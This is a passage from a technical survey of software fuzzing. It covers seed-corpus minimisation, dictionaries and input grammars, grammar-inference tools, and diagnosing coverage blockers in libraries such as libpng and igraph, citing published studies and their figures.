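Real corpora are much kinder to the greedy algorithm than this worst case. Herrera and colleagues compared two greedy tools with OptiMin, their own tool, which finds an exact optimum. Minset comes from Rebert, Cha and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing*, an earlier study that spent over 650 CPU-days on six selection algorithms and found 240 bugs in eight applications. The other greedy tool, afl-cmin, comes with AFL. For Poppler, a library that displays PDF documents, the three tools reduced the same collection of 99,986 files as follows:

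| Tool | What the subset must preserve | How the tool chooses | Files kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| afl-cmin | every edge, with a rough count of its executions | greedy, favouring small files | 2,273 |
| Minset | every edge | greedy, favouring files that add the most edges | 237 |
| OptiMin | every edge | exact, with the smallest total file size | 222 |

Across all targets, Minset selected an average of only five more files than OptiMin, and never more than 37 more. The selections made by afl-cmin averaged eight to nine times the size of theirs because it defines coverage more strictly. Like AFL during fuzzing, it treats an edge that runs once and an edge that runs many times as different coverage, and it preserves both.

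OptiMin uses a solver for logical constraints. Each edge has a rule that at least one of the seeds reaching it must stay, such as "A or E" for edge 4 in the example and "B" for edge 8. The solver looks for the smallest selection of seeds that satisfies every rule. Although the problem is hard in theory, this took 141 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to measure each file's coverage.

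### How much the choice of seeds matters

Herrera and colleagues used more than 33 CPU-years to compare six ways of choosing seeds: the full collection, an empty seed, the seeds supplied with a benchmark, and the selections of the three tools. They ran two versions of OptiMin. The targets came from Magma, a Google test suite and six popular open-source programs. Each combination of fuzzer, target and corpus had thirty 18-hour runs. AFL fuzzed all the targets, and AFL++ fuzzed those from Magma and the Google suite.

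These totals come from their detailed results for Magma. A bug counts if either fuzzer found it in at least one run. The last column is the average share of Poppler's code that AFL covered.

| Starting corpus | Magma bugs found, of 26 | Poppler code covered |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds supplied with Magma | 21 | 41.1% |
| Minset | 20 | 41.4% |
| afl-cmin | 18 | 41.1% |
| OptiMin, smallest total size | 18 | 41.3% |
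| OptiMin, also favouring high execution counts | 17 | 41.4% |
| Full collection | 15 | 36.0% |
| Empty seed | 14 | 1.5% |

The lead of the seeds supplied with Magma is partly an artefact, because they include regression tests for three of the bugs that Magma puts back. PHP's developers keep these files to check that old bugs stay fixed. The files triggered all three bugs without mutation, and only this corpus found two of them. The same files may have helped the hand-curated corpus in Wen and colleagues' comparison.

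To compare speed, the researchers calculated how long each bug survived on average, counting 18 hours for any run that never found it. They compared survival times using a log-rank test with a significance threshold of 0.05. They concluded that minimised corpora do better overall than empty ones, but the choice of minimisation tool has no statistically significant effect on bugs found or code covered.

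The full collection did badly mainly because it was too large to process. With 120,000 JPEG files as seeds, AFL ran Guetzli, a slow image compressor, 0.84 times a second. At that rate, it could complete about 54,000 runs in 18 hours, so it had tried fewer than half of the seeds when time ran out. AFL found the bug in Guetzli with every minimised corpus.

### What minimisation discards

A file can be useful to a fuzzer even if it reaches no new code. *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (Qian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that crashes on inputs beginning with "hello" and checks one letter at a time. Given the seeds "abcde", "jello" and an empty string, afl-cmin keeps only the empty string. All three fail at the first letter, so they have the same coverage, and the empty string is the smallest. But "jello" is one letter away from the crash. AFL++ found the crash from "jello"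 in all 30 runs, after 135 seconds on average. From the empty string, it did so within 24 hours in only nine runs, which took more than 11 hours on average.

Qian and colleagues built PoCo, a tool that looks for such seeds by temporarily disabling the checks that stop them. They tested it on eight Magma targets, with ten 24-hour runs of AFL++ for each corpus. The unminimised corpora, of 1,000 to 1,300 files each, led to 40 bugs and PoCo's selections to 39. afl-cmin's selections led to 37 bugs, or 38 with a few random files added back. OptiMin's selections were the smallest and led to the fewest bugs, 35. These differences are small for ten runs, and PoCo's advantage in coverage was under 1% on every target.

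The loss was much larger for the database SQLite. AFL++ reached 14,896 edges on average from all 1,068 seeds, 12,614 from the 82 that afl-cmin kept, and 11,161 from the 14 that OptiMin kept. This is hard to reconcile with Herrera and colleagues' conclusion that a minimised corpus is always better and that the choice of tool doesn't matter. Their study excluded SQLite because they couldn't find enough files for it, and many of their full collections were a hundred times larger than Qian and colleagues'. Minimisation is clearly worthwhile when the fuzzer could not otherwise get through its seeds, but the case for it is weaker with a thousand files and a fast target.

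Xie and colleagues similarly object that a fixed subset restricts the fuzzer to the same few seeds, which is especially wasteful when the fuzzer is stuck. Their program computes a new, partly random cover before the fuzzer chooses each seed, so a file left out of one cover can appear in the next. It increased AFL++'s coverage by 16.58% on one set of programs and by 3.57% on Google's FuzzBench benchmark. The method manages the corpus during a run, so it could be combined with any choice of starting seeds.

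### When an empty seed does better

Some researchers deliberately discard good corpora when comparing fuzzers. Herrera and colleagues cite two studies by Böhme and co-authors that removed the seeds supplied by OSS-Fuzz projects because fuzzers starting from those seeds soon stopped discovering new behaviour. This is sensible in a comparison, where there must be something left to discover, but when the goal is to find bugs, discarding the seeds makes the fuzzer spend time rediscovering code that they already reach.

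Some bugs are also easier to find without seeds. In Herrera and colleagues' study, fuzzing from the empty seed found 41 bugs across all targets, 21 of them at least as fast as from any other corpus. One bug was an endless loop in libtiff, a library for TIFF images. A TIFF file stores its images in a chain of directories, and the loop occurs when the chain leads back to itself. AFL found this bug in 11 of 30 runs from the empty seed, never from the full collection or Minset's selection, and once from each of the other corpora. The researchers suspect that mutations of a real TIFF file usually break its directories, so that libtiff rejects the file, whereas AFL could build a malformed but readable chain from the empty seed.

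They recommend an additional run with an empty seed to find shallow bugs quickly, but advise against relying on an empty seed in large-scale fuzzing. For eight of the 14 formats, their "empty" seed was actually a small file they wrote by hand with the bytes needed to pass the first checks.

Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, found that the effect of a seed depends on the fuzzer. When they ran AFL on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, for 24 hours at a time, the median run produced 382.5 crashing inputs from an empty seed and 102 from a valid video. But with AFL's coverage feedback switched off, the empty seed produced no crashing inputs and the video produced 5,000. Without feedback, a fuzzer cannot build a video step by step, so it depends on being given one. Counts of crashing inputs can greatly exaggerate the number of bugs. Klees and colleagues traced about 57,000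 crashing inputs in another program to nine bugs.

Seeds can also change which fuzzer looks better. On nm, a utility that lists the names defined in a program, AFLFast produced 1,239 crashing inputs and AFL produced 448 when both started from an empty seed, but they produced 24 and 23 when they started from a valid file. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several seed sets. Paaßen and Davi followed this advice in *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026), which compared three fuzzers for Rust on 20 projects, using both an empty seed and a default corpus. When a project had no corpus, they created 100 files by hand.

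Better feedback can replace some of what seeds provide. PNG files consist of labelled chunks, and a fuzzer can reach one location in libpng only with a chunk labelled "sRGB". In Herrera and colleagues' experiments, AFL never reached it from the empty seed, while AFL++, which tracked comparisons, took about 20 minutes on average. For FreeType, AFL++ covered 34% of the code from an empty file, twice as much as AFL, although both covered more than 44% from a minimised corpus. For Poppler, there was almost no improvement. From a minimal PDF file, AFL covered 1.5% of the code and AFL++ 1.8%, compared with 41% and 38% from the files that afl-cmin selected.

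## Dictionaries and input grammars: telling the fuzzer what valid input looks like

Seeds are examples of valid input, but they don't contain the rules that make them valid. Someone who knows the format can write those rules down in forms ranging from a list of words to a purpose-built programming language. The richer forms take more work to write, but the target rejects fewer of the fuzzer's inputs.

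### Dictionaries

A dictionary is the easiest option. For JSON, it might contain `true`, `false`, `null` and the brackets. For the toy program that crashes on "MAZE", a single entry would be enough, because the fuzzer could then insert all four bytes at once.

AFL inserts each of these tokens between every two neighbouring bytes of an input, and also writes it over every stretch of bytes as long as the token (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Superion*). With 50 tokens and an input of 1,000 bytes, AFL makes about 50,000 insertions, most of which damage the input. In the JavaScript statement `a = 01`, for example, it may put `const` in the middle of the number. Superion, an extension of AFL, treats each unbroken run of letters and digits as a unit and inserts tokens only at its ends. This halved the number of dictionary mutations but produced more inputs that reached new code.

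A dictionary doesn't specify where its tokens may go. For example, `return ) return` consists entirely of valid JavaScript tokens, but no JavaScript engine will run it.

### A grammar for small expressions

A context-free grammar adds such rules. Each rule gives one way to replace a named part of the input with characters, other named parts or both. This one describes arithmetic on single digits:

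```
1.  Expr  → Digit
2.  Expr  → Expr + Expr
3.  Expr  → Expr * Expr
4.  Expr  → ( Expr )
5.  Digit → 0 | 1 | 2 | ... | 9
```

To generate an input, the fuzzer starts from `Expr` and applies randomly chosen rules until only characters remain. One possible derivation is:

```
Expr
→ Expr * Expr               rule 3
→ ( Expr ) * Expr           rule 4
→ ( Expr + Expr ) * Expr    rule 2
→ (1+2)*3                   rules 1 and 5, three times each
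```

The fuzzer stores the derivation as a tree, in which each `Expr` is a node with the text it produced below it. It can then mutate the input by replacing one subtree with another of the same kind. Suppose that it has also generated `4*(5+6)`. If it takes `(5+6)` from there and puts it in place of the `2`, it gets `(1+(5+6))*3`. The result of such a swap is always valid, because the grammar allows any `Expr` wherever an `Expr` stands. Changes to individual bytes have no such guarantee:

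| Change to `(1+2)*3` | Result | Parser's response |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the subtree `2` for `(5+6)` | `(1+(5+6))*3` | accepts |
| Flip the lowest bit of `1` | `(0+2)*3` | accepts |
| Flip the lowest bit of `)` | `(1+2(*3` | rejects |

Flipping a single bit in the seven bytes gives a valid expression in 12 of 56 cases. Ten of those flips change a digit and two change an operator. None changes the expression's structure, so a parser handles all 12 results in much the same way.

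Random derivation has biases of its own. Aschermann, Jauernig and colleagues (2019), in *NAUTILUS*, describe a grammar in which a statement is either the fixed text `return 1` or an assignment. If the generator chooses between the two with equal probability, about half of its statements are `return 1`. Their fuzzer, NAUTILUS, therefore filters out inputs it generated recently.

### Combining grammars with coverage feedback

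NAUTILUS needs a grammar and the target's source code but no seed corpus. It generates 1,000 random inputs and runs them. When an input reaches a new edge, NAUTILUS shrinks it by replacing each subtree with the smallest possible one, as long as the input still reaches that edge. It then keeps the tree for further mutation. To mutate a tree, it can generate a new subtree at some node, try the other rules that apply there, repeat a recursive part to nest it more deeply, or splice in a subtree from another kept input. It also deliberately breaks the grammar by flipping bits in the text of a subtree, which can turn `1+2` into `1xf`, in case the parser mishandles the result.

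Aschermann and colleagues tested NAUTILUS on four interpreters for programming languages. They gave AFL considerable help, namely a dictionary of the strings in the grammar and 1,000 inputs generated from the grammar as seeds. Each configuration had twenty 24-hour runs. The figures are average shares of the target's branches:

| Interpreter | The 1,000 seeds alone | AFL | NAUTILUS without coverage feedback | NAUTILUS |
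|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChakraCore (JavaScript) | 14.7% | 15.8% | 18.6% | 34.0% |
| mruby (Ruby) | 25.7% | 28.0% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| PHP | 2.2% | 2.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Lua | 39.4% | 54.4% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

On three of the four interpreters, AFL barely got beyond its seeds. The paper concludes that the grammar beat AFL in every case even without feedback, but its own figures show AFL ahead on Lua. Combining the grammar with feedback did best on all four. NAUTILUS also found 13 new bugs, while neither AFL nor IFuzzer, an older grammar-based fuzzer for JavaScript, found any.

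The researchers' edits to the grammars contributed to these results. They started from public grammars written for parsing. They replaced the rule for identifiers with a list of names from the documentation or the program itself, since a random name would hardly ever match an existing function. They also cut back the rules for numbers and strings, which would otherwise have taken up much of the fuzzer's time. For mruby, they read earlier security reports and noticed that almost none of the bugs depended on special strings or numbers. They then wrote a narrower grammar with few literals and only one way to call a method, and used it to find several security vulnerabilities.

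Superion instead starts from sample files, parses them with the grammar, and swaps subtrees within and between files. If a file has 100 subtrees and the file it is paired with has 500, there are 100 × (100 + 500) = 60,000 possible swaps, so Superion caps the number it tries.

One of the vulnerabilities Superion found was in WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari. To trigger it, a script must search a string for a pattern, assign a shorter string to `RegExp.input`, and then read `RegExp.rightContext`. WebKit applied positions from the old string to the new one and computed a length of 1 − 2 = −1. One sample script contained the search, and another printed the two properties. Superion built the trigger from pieces of both over several rounds of mutation, keeping the intermediate scripts because they reached new code.

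Wang and colleagues fuzzed four programs for about three months. Superion's line coverage was on average 16.7 percentage points higher than AFL's, with the largest gain on ChakraCore (76.9% against 54.5%) and the smallest on Jerryscript (88.2% against 84.0%), both JavaScript engines. Superion found 31 new bugs, while AFL found six, all of which Superion also found. The gap was much smaller in libplist, which reads XML (11 bugs to 5), than in the three JavaScript engines (20 to 1). The XML grammar has only eight symbols and the JavaScript grammar has 98, so random byte changes are much more likely to produce valid XML than valid JavaScript.

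### Schemas, custom mutators and intermediate languages

Many formats have rules that no context-free grammar can express. In XML, a closing tag must repeat the name in the opening tag, and in many binary formats, a length field must match the data that follows it. Steinhöfel and Zeller (2022) generated 10,000 strings from an XML grammar, and only one contained a matching pair of tags. Their specification language, ISLa, lets people add constraints to a grammar, such as that two names must be equal. NAUTILUS solves the same problem with small scripts, such as one for XML elements that takes a name and writes it into both tags.

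libFuzzer allows the author of a harness to supply a custom mutator, a function that replaces or supplements the usual byte mutations. For a compressed format, this function can decompress the input, change the contents and compress them again. It can also recompute a checksum after every change, so that the target's check no longer stops the fuzzer.

Google's libprotobuf-mutator library supplies the mutations, and the harness author describes the input as a typed schema in Protocol Buffers, Google's language for structured data. A schema for a drawing program might define a command as a colour from a fixed list and two whole numbers. The library then picks another colour from the list, changes a number, or adds, removes or copies whole commands. The harness converts each result into the file or function calls that the target expects, and the conversion code can enforce rules such as matching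 lengths. Ordinary sample files can't serve as seeds unless someone also writes code to convert them into the schema's format.

Fuzzilli, an open-source fuzzer from Google for JavaScript engines, encodes still more knowledge. A random JavaScript program may be grammatically perfect and still stop at its second line because it calls a method that doesn't exist. That is a serious obstacle to testing an engine's just-in-time compiler, which optimises code only after it has run many times. Fuzzilli therefore builds programs in its own intermediate language, FuzzIL, in which each instruction lists the variables it reads and creates:

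```
v0 <- LoadInteger 7
v1 <- LoadInteger 5
v2 <- BinaryOperation v0 '+' v1
```

Before each run, Fuzzilli translates the program into JavaScript. A mutation may change the operator or make the last instruction read `v0` twice, but it can't make an instruction use a variable that doesn't exist yet. Fuzzilli also tracks the likely type of each variable, so it can usually choose a method that the object has. Its developers had to model JavaScript's operations and built-in objects by hand, and must extend the model as the language grows.

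### System-call descriptions in syzkaller

The largest practical example of such hand-written knowledge is in syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating-system kernels. Programs request services from the kernel through system calls, so an input for syzkaller is a sequence of calls with their arguments. Random arguments achieve little. To read from a file, for example, a program must pass a number that the kernel returned when the program opened that file.

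syzkaller takes this information from descriptions in a special language. The following description is for an imaginary camera driver:

```
resource fd_cam[fd]

openat$cam(fd const[AT_FDCWD], file ptr[in, string["/dev/cam"]],
           flags flags[open_flags], mode const[0]) fd_cam

ioctl$CAM_SETUP(fd fd_cam, cmd const[CAM_SETUP], arg ptr[in, cam_setup])

cam_setup {
    mode  flags[cam_modes, int32]
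    size  len[data, int32]
    data  ptr[in, array[int8]]
}

cam_modes = CAM_MONO, CAM_COLOUR, CAM_NIGHT
```

It contains three kinds of knowledge:

- **Types.** The setup command takes a pointer to a structure with two 32-bit numbers and a pointer to some data. syzkaller fills in `size` from the length of the data.
- **Resources.** Opening the camera returns an `fd_cam`, which the setup command needs. syzkaller can therefore place the opening call before the setup call and pass the result along.
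- **Flag values.** The mode should be one of three named constants, or a combination of them, out of more than four billion possible numbers.

`ioctl` is a general-purpose system call through which each driver offers its own commands, so this one call can lead to thousands of interfaces. syzkaller's maintainers, kernel developers and outside researchers have described many of them by hand. They work mainly from the kernel's header files and source code, because many drivers don't document their commands. Tools look up the numerical values of the constants, and some can derive whole descriptions from the source code. Researchers have also used language models to derive descriptions.

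If nobody has described a driver, syzkaller has to guess both the command number and the layout of the data. It can sometimes find the number by tracking the values that the kernel compares. The layout is harder to guess, especially if it contains pointers, because a random address almost never points to usable data. Most of the driver then remains untested, however long syzkaller runs. The same problem arises when developers add a command to a driver and nobody updates its description.

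### What a grammar leaves out

A fuzzer that generates only valid inputs from its grammar never tests how the parser handles an unclosed bracket or a misspelt keyword. Early in Wang and colleagues' runs, simple bit and byte flips produced the most inputs with new coverage, partly because broken inputs reached error-handling code. Subtree swaps overtook them later. Both Superion and NAUTILUS therefore keep some byte-level mutations, and syzkaller occasionally violates its own descriptions by passing undefined flags or wrong lengths. According to the documentation of *Nautilus 2.0*, the current version, users should supply a grammar of "semi-valid" inputs.

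A grammar copied from the official specification can also miss inputs that matter, because programs often accept inputs that the specification forbids. *Input Grammars in Practice*, a doctoral dissertation (Bettscheider, 2025), gives several examples. In JSON the keys of an object must be strings, but one parser also accepted `{1: "foo"}`. The small JavaScript engine mjs accepted `let a b`, without the comma that the language requires. A fuzzer that follows the standard would never generate these inputs, so it can't find a bug that occurs when later code receives a number as a key.

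Omissions from a grammar can also be deliberate. The narrow mruby grammar focused the search on combinations of method calls, but the fuzzer would miss any bug that needs an unusual string.

### Inferring a grammar from examples

Writing a grammar by hand is slow, and the format may have no usable documentation. Researchers have therefore tried to infer grammars automatically. GLADE, which Bastani, Sharma and colleagues (2016) presented in *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, needs a few valid inputs and a program that accepts or rejects new ones. It doesn't look at the program's code. The paper works through an example with a simplified form of XML, starting from the single input `<a>hi</a>`:

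1. GLADE proposes that the whole string can repeat any number of times. It tests the empty string and two copies in a row. The program accepts both, so GLADE adopts the proposal.
2. It looks for repetition inside the string. The fragment `<a>hi</a` fails, because the program rejects `<a>hi</a<a>hi</a>`. The fragment `hi` passes, because the program accepts `<a></a>` and `<a>hihi</a>`.
3. It tests `<a>h</a>` and `<a>i</a>`, and concludes that the two letters can appear separately and in any order.
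4. It tries other characters in each position. Any lower-case letter can replace `h` or `i`, but nothing can replace `<`.
5. It tests whether plain text can stand where the tagged element stood, and the reverse. Both work, so it concludes that elements can contain other elements, to any depth.

GLADE has recovered the whole toy language from nine characters and a series of yes-or-no answers. But it checks each rule with only a few tests, so it can adopt one that fails on other inputs. It also never revises a choice, so an early mistake can keep it from finding the nesting.

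Researchers judge an inferred grammar by two measures. Precision P is the share of strings generated from the grammar that the program accepts. Recall R is the share of valid inputs that the grammar covers. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A grammar that only lists its samples has perfect precision and almost no recall, while one that allows every string has the opposite problem. Bastani and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, close to 1.0 for four test languages, with 50 samples each. In fuzzing experiments that counted only valid inputs, their tool GLADE covered up to six times as many new lines as the fuzzers they compared it with, including AFL.

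Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller (2022), in *Synthesizing Input Grammars*, spent about six person-months rebuilding GLADE from the description in its paper but could not reproduce the published scores. Their version had trouble with even simple languages, scored much lower, and produced enormous grammars that essentially listed inputs. They concluded that the published scores were too optimistic and that some measured accuracy on the wrong language.

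Bendrissou and colleagues at first assumed that an error in their rebuilt version explained the discrepancy. But the developers of Arvada, a newer tool, tested the original GLADE program and also found large grammars and low scores. On average, Arvada's F1 score was about three times GLADE's. Bendrissou and colleagues consider GLADE's grammars acceptable for fuzzing but poor as descriptions of a format. Even for fuzzing, a grammar that mostly lists inputs may add little to the samples it was built from.

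### Inferring a grammar from the parser

Other methods track how the program processes its input. AUTOGRAM labels every input character and follows the labels as the program copies and stores data. If one function handles a stretch of the input, or one variable stores it, AUTOGRAM treats that stretch as a unit of the grammar. For instance, when a Java program splits a web address, the protocol, host and path end up in separate variables, so each becomes a unit.

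The grammar that AUTOGRAM inferred from three web addresses has the right parts in the right order, but it allows only port 80 and only the query `foo=bar&lorem=ipsum`, because the samples contained no others.

Mimid infers a grammar by observing which functions, loops and branches are active when the parser processes each character. It is designed for recursive descent parsers, in which each element of the format has its own function. For example, the characters processed by a function named `json_list` belong to a list, and when that function calls another, the grammar gets a nested element. Mimid can also name its rules after the functions. *Inferring Input Grammars from Dynamic Control Flow* (2019), which introduced Mimid, points out that GLADE has no access to the program's structure or names.

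Mimid still depends on sample inputs. Bettscheider's tool, Stalagmite, needs none because it uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknown and works out which values would send the parser down each path. Its grammars had precision and recall above 99% for seven of nine parsers. The weakest result was for mjs, with 65% precision and 84% recall. *Generating Inputs for Grammar Mining using Dynamic Symbolic Execution* (2025) describes a related method that starts with a one-character input and extends it step by step.

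High scores in this field should be treated with some caution, because the usual test favours short inputs. Bettscheider demonstrated this with a grammar for JSON that permits every possible string, but only through a rule more than ten steps deep. The usual test stops expanding at about that depth, so it generated only digits, which are all valid JSON. The grammar therefore achieved perfect precision and recall, even though it was worthless.

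In *How Good are Input Grammar Miners*, Bettscheider and Zeller (2026) re-scored five grammar miners with inputs that systematically combine grammar elements at greater depth. Arvada's precision on Tiny-C, a miniature version of C, fell from 75% with the shallowest combinations to 46% with the deepest. In the dissertation's detailed results, Mimid's precision held up, but its recall for mjs dropped from the 96% originally reported to 13%. A fuzzer using that grammar would generate mostly valid scripts but miss a large part of the language.

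Grammars for full programming languages are even harder to infer. *Context-Free Grammar Inference for Complex Programming Languages in Black Box Settings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Crucio, which, like GLADE, infers grammars from samples and accept-or-reject answers. Crucio produced grammars for C, C++, Java, Lua and Rust, on which two earlier tools ran out of memory or failed to finish. Its grammars had an average F1 score of 0.698, calculated with a stricter measure of precision than usual. Precision for Rust was only 42%.

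All of these tools automate part of the work, but each starts from something that people have already supplied:

| Tool | Sample inputs | What it gets from the program | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLADE | a few, valid | accepts or rejects an input | a format in which early choices rarely mislead the search |
| Crucio | 30 to 254 source files per language | accepts or rejects an input | preset rules for splitting text into tokens |
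| AUTOGRAM | yes | where each character travels | a program that stores or handles the parts separately |
| Mimid | yes | the code that processes each character | a recursive descent parser in C or Python |
| Stalagmite | none | the paths through the source code | a recursive descent parser that reads its input in order |

Even the tool that needs no samples took some preparation, because three of the nine parsers first split their input into tokens, and Bettscheider had to write 5 to 15 lines of code for these to connect the two stages. He raises a more basic objection to the tools that do need samples, which is that anyone who already has a large and varied collection of inputs could simply use it for testing.

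## What people do when the fuzzer stalls

Even with good seeds and a grammar, a fuzzer eventually stops reaching new code. *Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2023) reports that most fuzzers in a 2023 competition reached a coverage plateau within 14 hours during 23-hour runs on libpng. More computing time helps little at that point. Someone has to find the fuzz blockers, the conditions that no input has passed, and then change the inputs, the harness, the target or the feedback that guides the search.

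### Input-dependent and input-independent blockers

*InsightQL* (Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2025) divides blockers by whether the fuzzer's input can influence the condition. If it can, the blocker is input-dependent, and a suitable input would get past it. An input-independent blocker depends on something else, usually how the harness calls the library, so no input will get past it.

Their classification, which they describe as unfinished, has nine categories. Most of the examples below come from the 2023 study, which examined libpng and igraph, a library for analysing networks.

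| Does the input matter? | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | a specific value, or "magic number" | the signature "MAZE" |
| Yes | an extreme input | igraph's error handling for graphs with too many vertices or edges |
| No | another value for an argument | an igraph harness passes only a directed graph, so the code for undirected graphs never runs |
| No | a call to another version of a function | an igraph harness calls a version that skips part of the calculation |
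| No | a repeated call | some libpng code runs only after a second call to the initialisation function |
| No | a call that changes a setting | libpng converts colour to grey only if the caller asks for it |
| No | a call that enables a feature | libpng processes unknown chunks only if the caller registers them |
| No | a different order of calls | libpng has error handling for calls in an unexpected order |
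| No | a different external configuration | igraph has placeholder error handlers for the language R, but its R interface installs its own |

Gao and colleagues illustrate the two groups with a small program modelled on libpng. The version here is shorter and corrects the type of `x`. The published listing declares `x` as an 8-bit number, so the product in `process` could not exceed 255 × 4 × 2 = 2,040 and the first condition could never be true.

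```c
#define OPTION_A 0x01
#define OPTION_B 0x10

typedef struct {
    uint32_t x;
    uint32_t y;     /* 1 to 4 */
    uint8_t  z;     /* 1 or 2 */
} Image;

uint32_t flags = 0;
void set_option_A(void) { flags |= OPTION_A; }
void set_option_B(void) { flags |= OPTION_B; }

/* fills img from the input; returns 0 if y or z is out of range */
int parse(const uint8_t *data, size_t size, Image *img);

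void process(const Image *img) {
    uint32_t t = img->x * img->y * img->z;
    if (t == 0xFFFFFFFF)                        /* blocker 1 */
        abort();
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Image img;
    if (!parse(data, size, &img)) return 0;
    set_option_A();
    if (flags & OPTION_A) { /* one transformation */ }
    if (flags & OPTION_B) { /* another one */ }  /* blocker 2 */
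    process(&img);
    return 0;
}
```

Blocker 1 is input-dependent. Suppose that `x` is a random 32-bit number and that `y` and `z` are random within their limits, which gives 2³² × 4 × 2 = 2³⁵ combinations. The multiplication keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the product. Because 0xFFFFFFFF is odd, `y` and `z` must both be odd, so `z` is 1 and `y` is 1 or 3. Each case has exactly one solution for `x`: 0xFFFFFFFF if `y` is 1, and 0x55555555 if `y` is 3. The probability of passing is therefore

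2 / 2³⁵ = 2⁻³⁴,

or about 1 in 17 billion. At 10,000 runs a second, blind guessing would take about 20 days on average.

A real fuzzer may be much faster. AFL++'s *fuzzing in depth* describes a mode that records the values the target compares and copies them into the input at different places. This works as long as the target doesn't transform the input before comparing it. When `y` and `z` are both 1, `t` equals `x`, so copying 0xFFFFFFFF over `x` passes the check. This method can't find the other solution because 0x55555555 doesn't appear in any comparison.

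Blocker 2 is input-independent. The fuzzer's bytes don't affect `OPTION_B`, so the fuzzer can't get past this blocker however long it runs. Calling `set_option_B` in the harness removes it. Ideally, one byte of the input would decide whether the harness makes that call, so that the fuzzer tests the program with and without the option. The harness would then also have to reset `flags` at the start of each run.

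In a coverage report, both blockers appear as a condition that has run many times, followed by code that has never run. Someone who mistakes the second blocker for the first may spend weeks trying longer runs or more advanced fuzzers.

Fuzzers still have trouble with many input-dependent conditions. *TEPHRA* (Sarafov, Markvica and Brunthaler, 2025) tested 31 fuzzers on small generated programs with one obstacle each, such as a chain of four comparisons with 16-bit numbers, and ran each program at least 60 times per fuzzer. The tests favoured the fuzzers as much as possible, because every new edge that didn't end the program led towards the goal. All 31 still struggled with some obstacles, such as conditions on floating-point numbers and character strings. In ImageMagick, an image-processing suite that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously, two nested floating-point comparisons stop every fuzzer that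 the service uses.

### Finding the cause

Fuzz Introspector automates the first part of the diagnosis. According to the announcement by Chang, Emamdoost and colleagues, it extracts from the source code a tree of the function calls each harness could trigger and marks which ones ran. It then lists the blockers for that harness and suggests functions that would make good additional entry points. Its ranking of the blockers takes into account how much unexecuted code lies behind each one and how complex that code is. OSS-Fuzz publishes these reports for its projects.

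The reports show where progress stops, but an analyst still has to find out why. For one blocker in libpng, Gao and colleagues worked backwards from the unexecuted code:

1. The function `png_handle_unknown` never ran. libpng calls it only if another function, `png_chunk_unknown_handling`, returns something other than zero.
2. That function returned zero for every input in a corpus that had grown over more than six years of fuzzing.
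3. For it to return anything else, the caller must first specify which unknown chunks libpng should keep, using `png_set_keep_unknown_chunks`.
4. The harness never made that call.

To add the call, the researchers would have had to supply valid arguments and functions to process the chunks. Instead, they wrote a new harness with libpng's simplified interface, which makes the call automatically, and the blocked code ran. They found no code in libpng that used this interface, so a generator such as FUDGE, which learns from existing callers, might have failed.

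The person who did most of this work had a master's degree in information technology but no prior knowledge of the libraries' code. He spent over 260 hours on it, working four hours a day for three months. All 12 of the top blockers in libpng were input-independent. For igraph, Fuzz Introspector reported 132 blockers across 11 harnesses, or 22 after he removed duplicates. Nine of these were input-independent and three needed extreme inputs. The other ten were either ambiguous, mostly because they involved failed memory allocations, or false alarms, because another harness had already reached the code.

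GitHub's article on continuous fuzzing recommends fault injection, which means deliberately making operations such as memory allocation fail during a run. This executes error-handling code without needing an input large enough to exhaust memory.

None of the blockers in libpng or igraph was a magic number, although fuzzing research has paid much attention to them. One explanation is that modern fuzzers handle them well. Gao and colleagues also point out that Fuzz Introspector showed only the top 12 blockers per harness, so magic numbers may have been further down the list. The tool also didn't separate the original seeds from inputs the fuzzer had found. If a seed already contained the right value, the condition didn't appear as a blocker, even if the fuzzer could never have passed it alone.

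According to *InsightQL*, removing ten blockers in libpng through manual analysis raised coverage from 39.29% to 51.67%. The gain came from changes to the harness, and it is large for a library that had already been fuzzed continuously for years. But few maintainers could spend months on such an analysis.

### Automating part of the diagnosis

Gao and colleagues therefore built InsightQL, which extends CodeQL, a tool that turns source code into a searchable database. InsightQL adds values recorded while the target runs. The analyst right-clicks a variable in a code editor and chooses one of three queries:

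- **Does the input affect this variable?** The query first traces the flow of data through the source code. If it finds no connection, it looks for numerical relationships between recorded values, for instance two pointers that always hold the same address.
- **Which values does the variable take?** The result can indicate whether the fuzzer is getting close to the value it needs.
- **Is a call missing?** The query searches for functions that would set the required option but that the harness never calls. For blocker 2 in the example, it returns `set_option_B`.

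The researchers tried InsightQL on 14 libraries for which Fuzz Introspector had reported 295 blockers. They resolved 29 of the blockers, including 16 in libpng, by following the suggestions from the third query. After 24 hours of fuzzing, line coverage was 13.90 percentage points higher in libpng, 10.17 in FreeType and between 1.48 and 3.99 in four other libraries. Coverage didn't change in seven libraries, and InsightQL failed to run properly on the remaining one. The new harnesses exposed one previously unknown bug in FreeType.

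InsightQL found 17 missing settings in libpng, and the manual analysis had found six. Coverage of the current libpng version was 53.70% with InsightQL's suggestions and 47.78% with the manual fixes. The comparison somewhat favors InsightQL because its developers already knew libpng's blockers well and had designed its queries around them.

In these results, the finding that most of the top blockers are input-independent holds for libpng, but in igraph only nine of 22 were clearly input-independent. Across the 14 libraries, InsightQL traced 102 blockers to the input and matched 36 to missing calls or argument values. It left more than half of the blockers unclassified, so the overall proportions are still unknown.

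There is even less evidence on whether InsightQL saves people time. Its user study had two participants, both co-authors, one of whom had developed InsightQL. The other took about twice as long as the developer to set up the fuzzer, but only 29% longer to work with the queries. Neither did the same task without InsightQL, so the study can't show how much time the tool saves.

### Patching the target

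Changing the target is sometimes easier than satisfying its checks. GitHub's workflow begins with removing checksums, reducing randomness and dropping unnecessary delays. Randomness can make the same input take different paths on different runs, which makes coverage feedback unreliable and crashes hard to reproduce. A ten-millisecond delay in each run limits the fuzzer to 100 runs a second.

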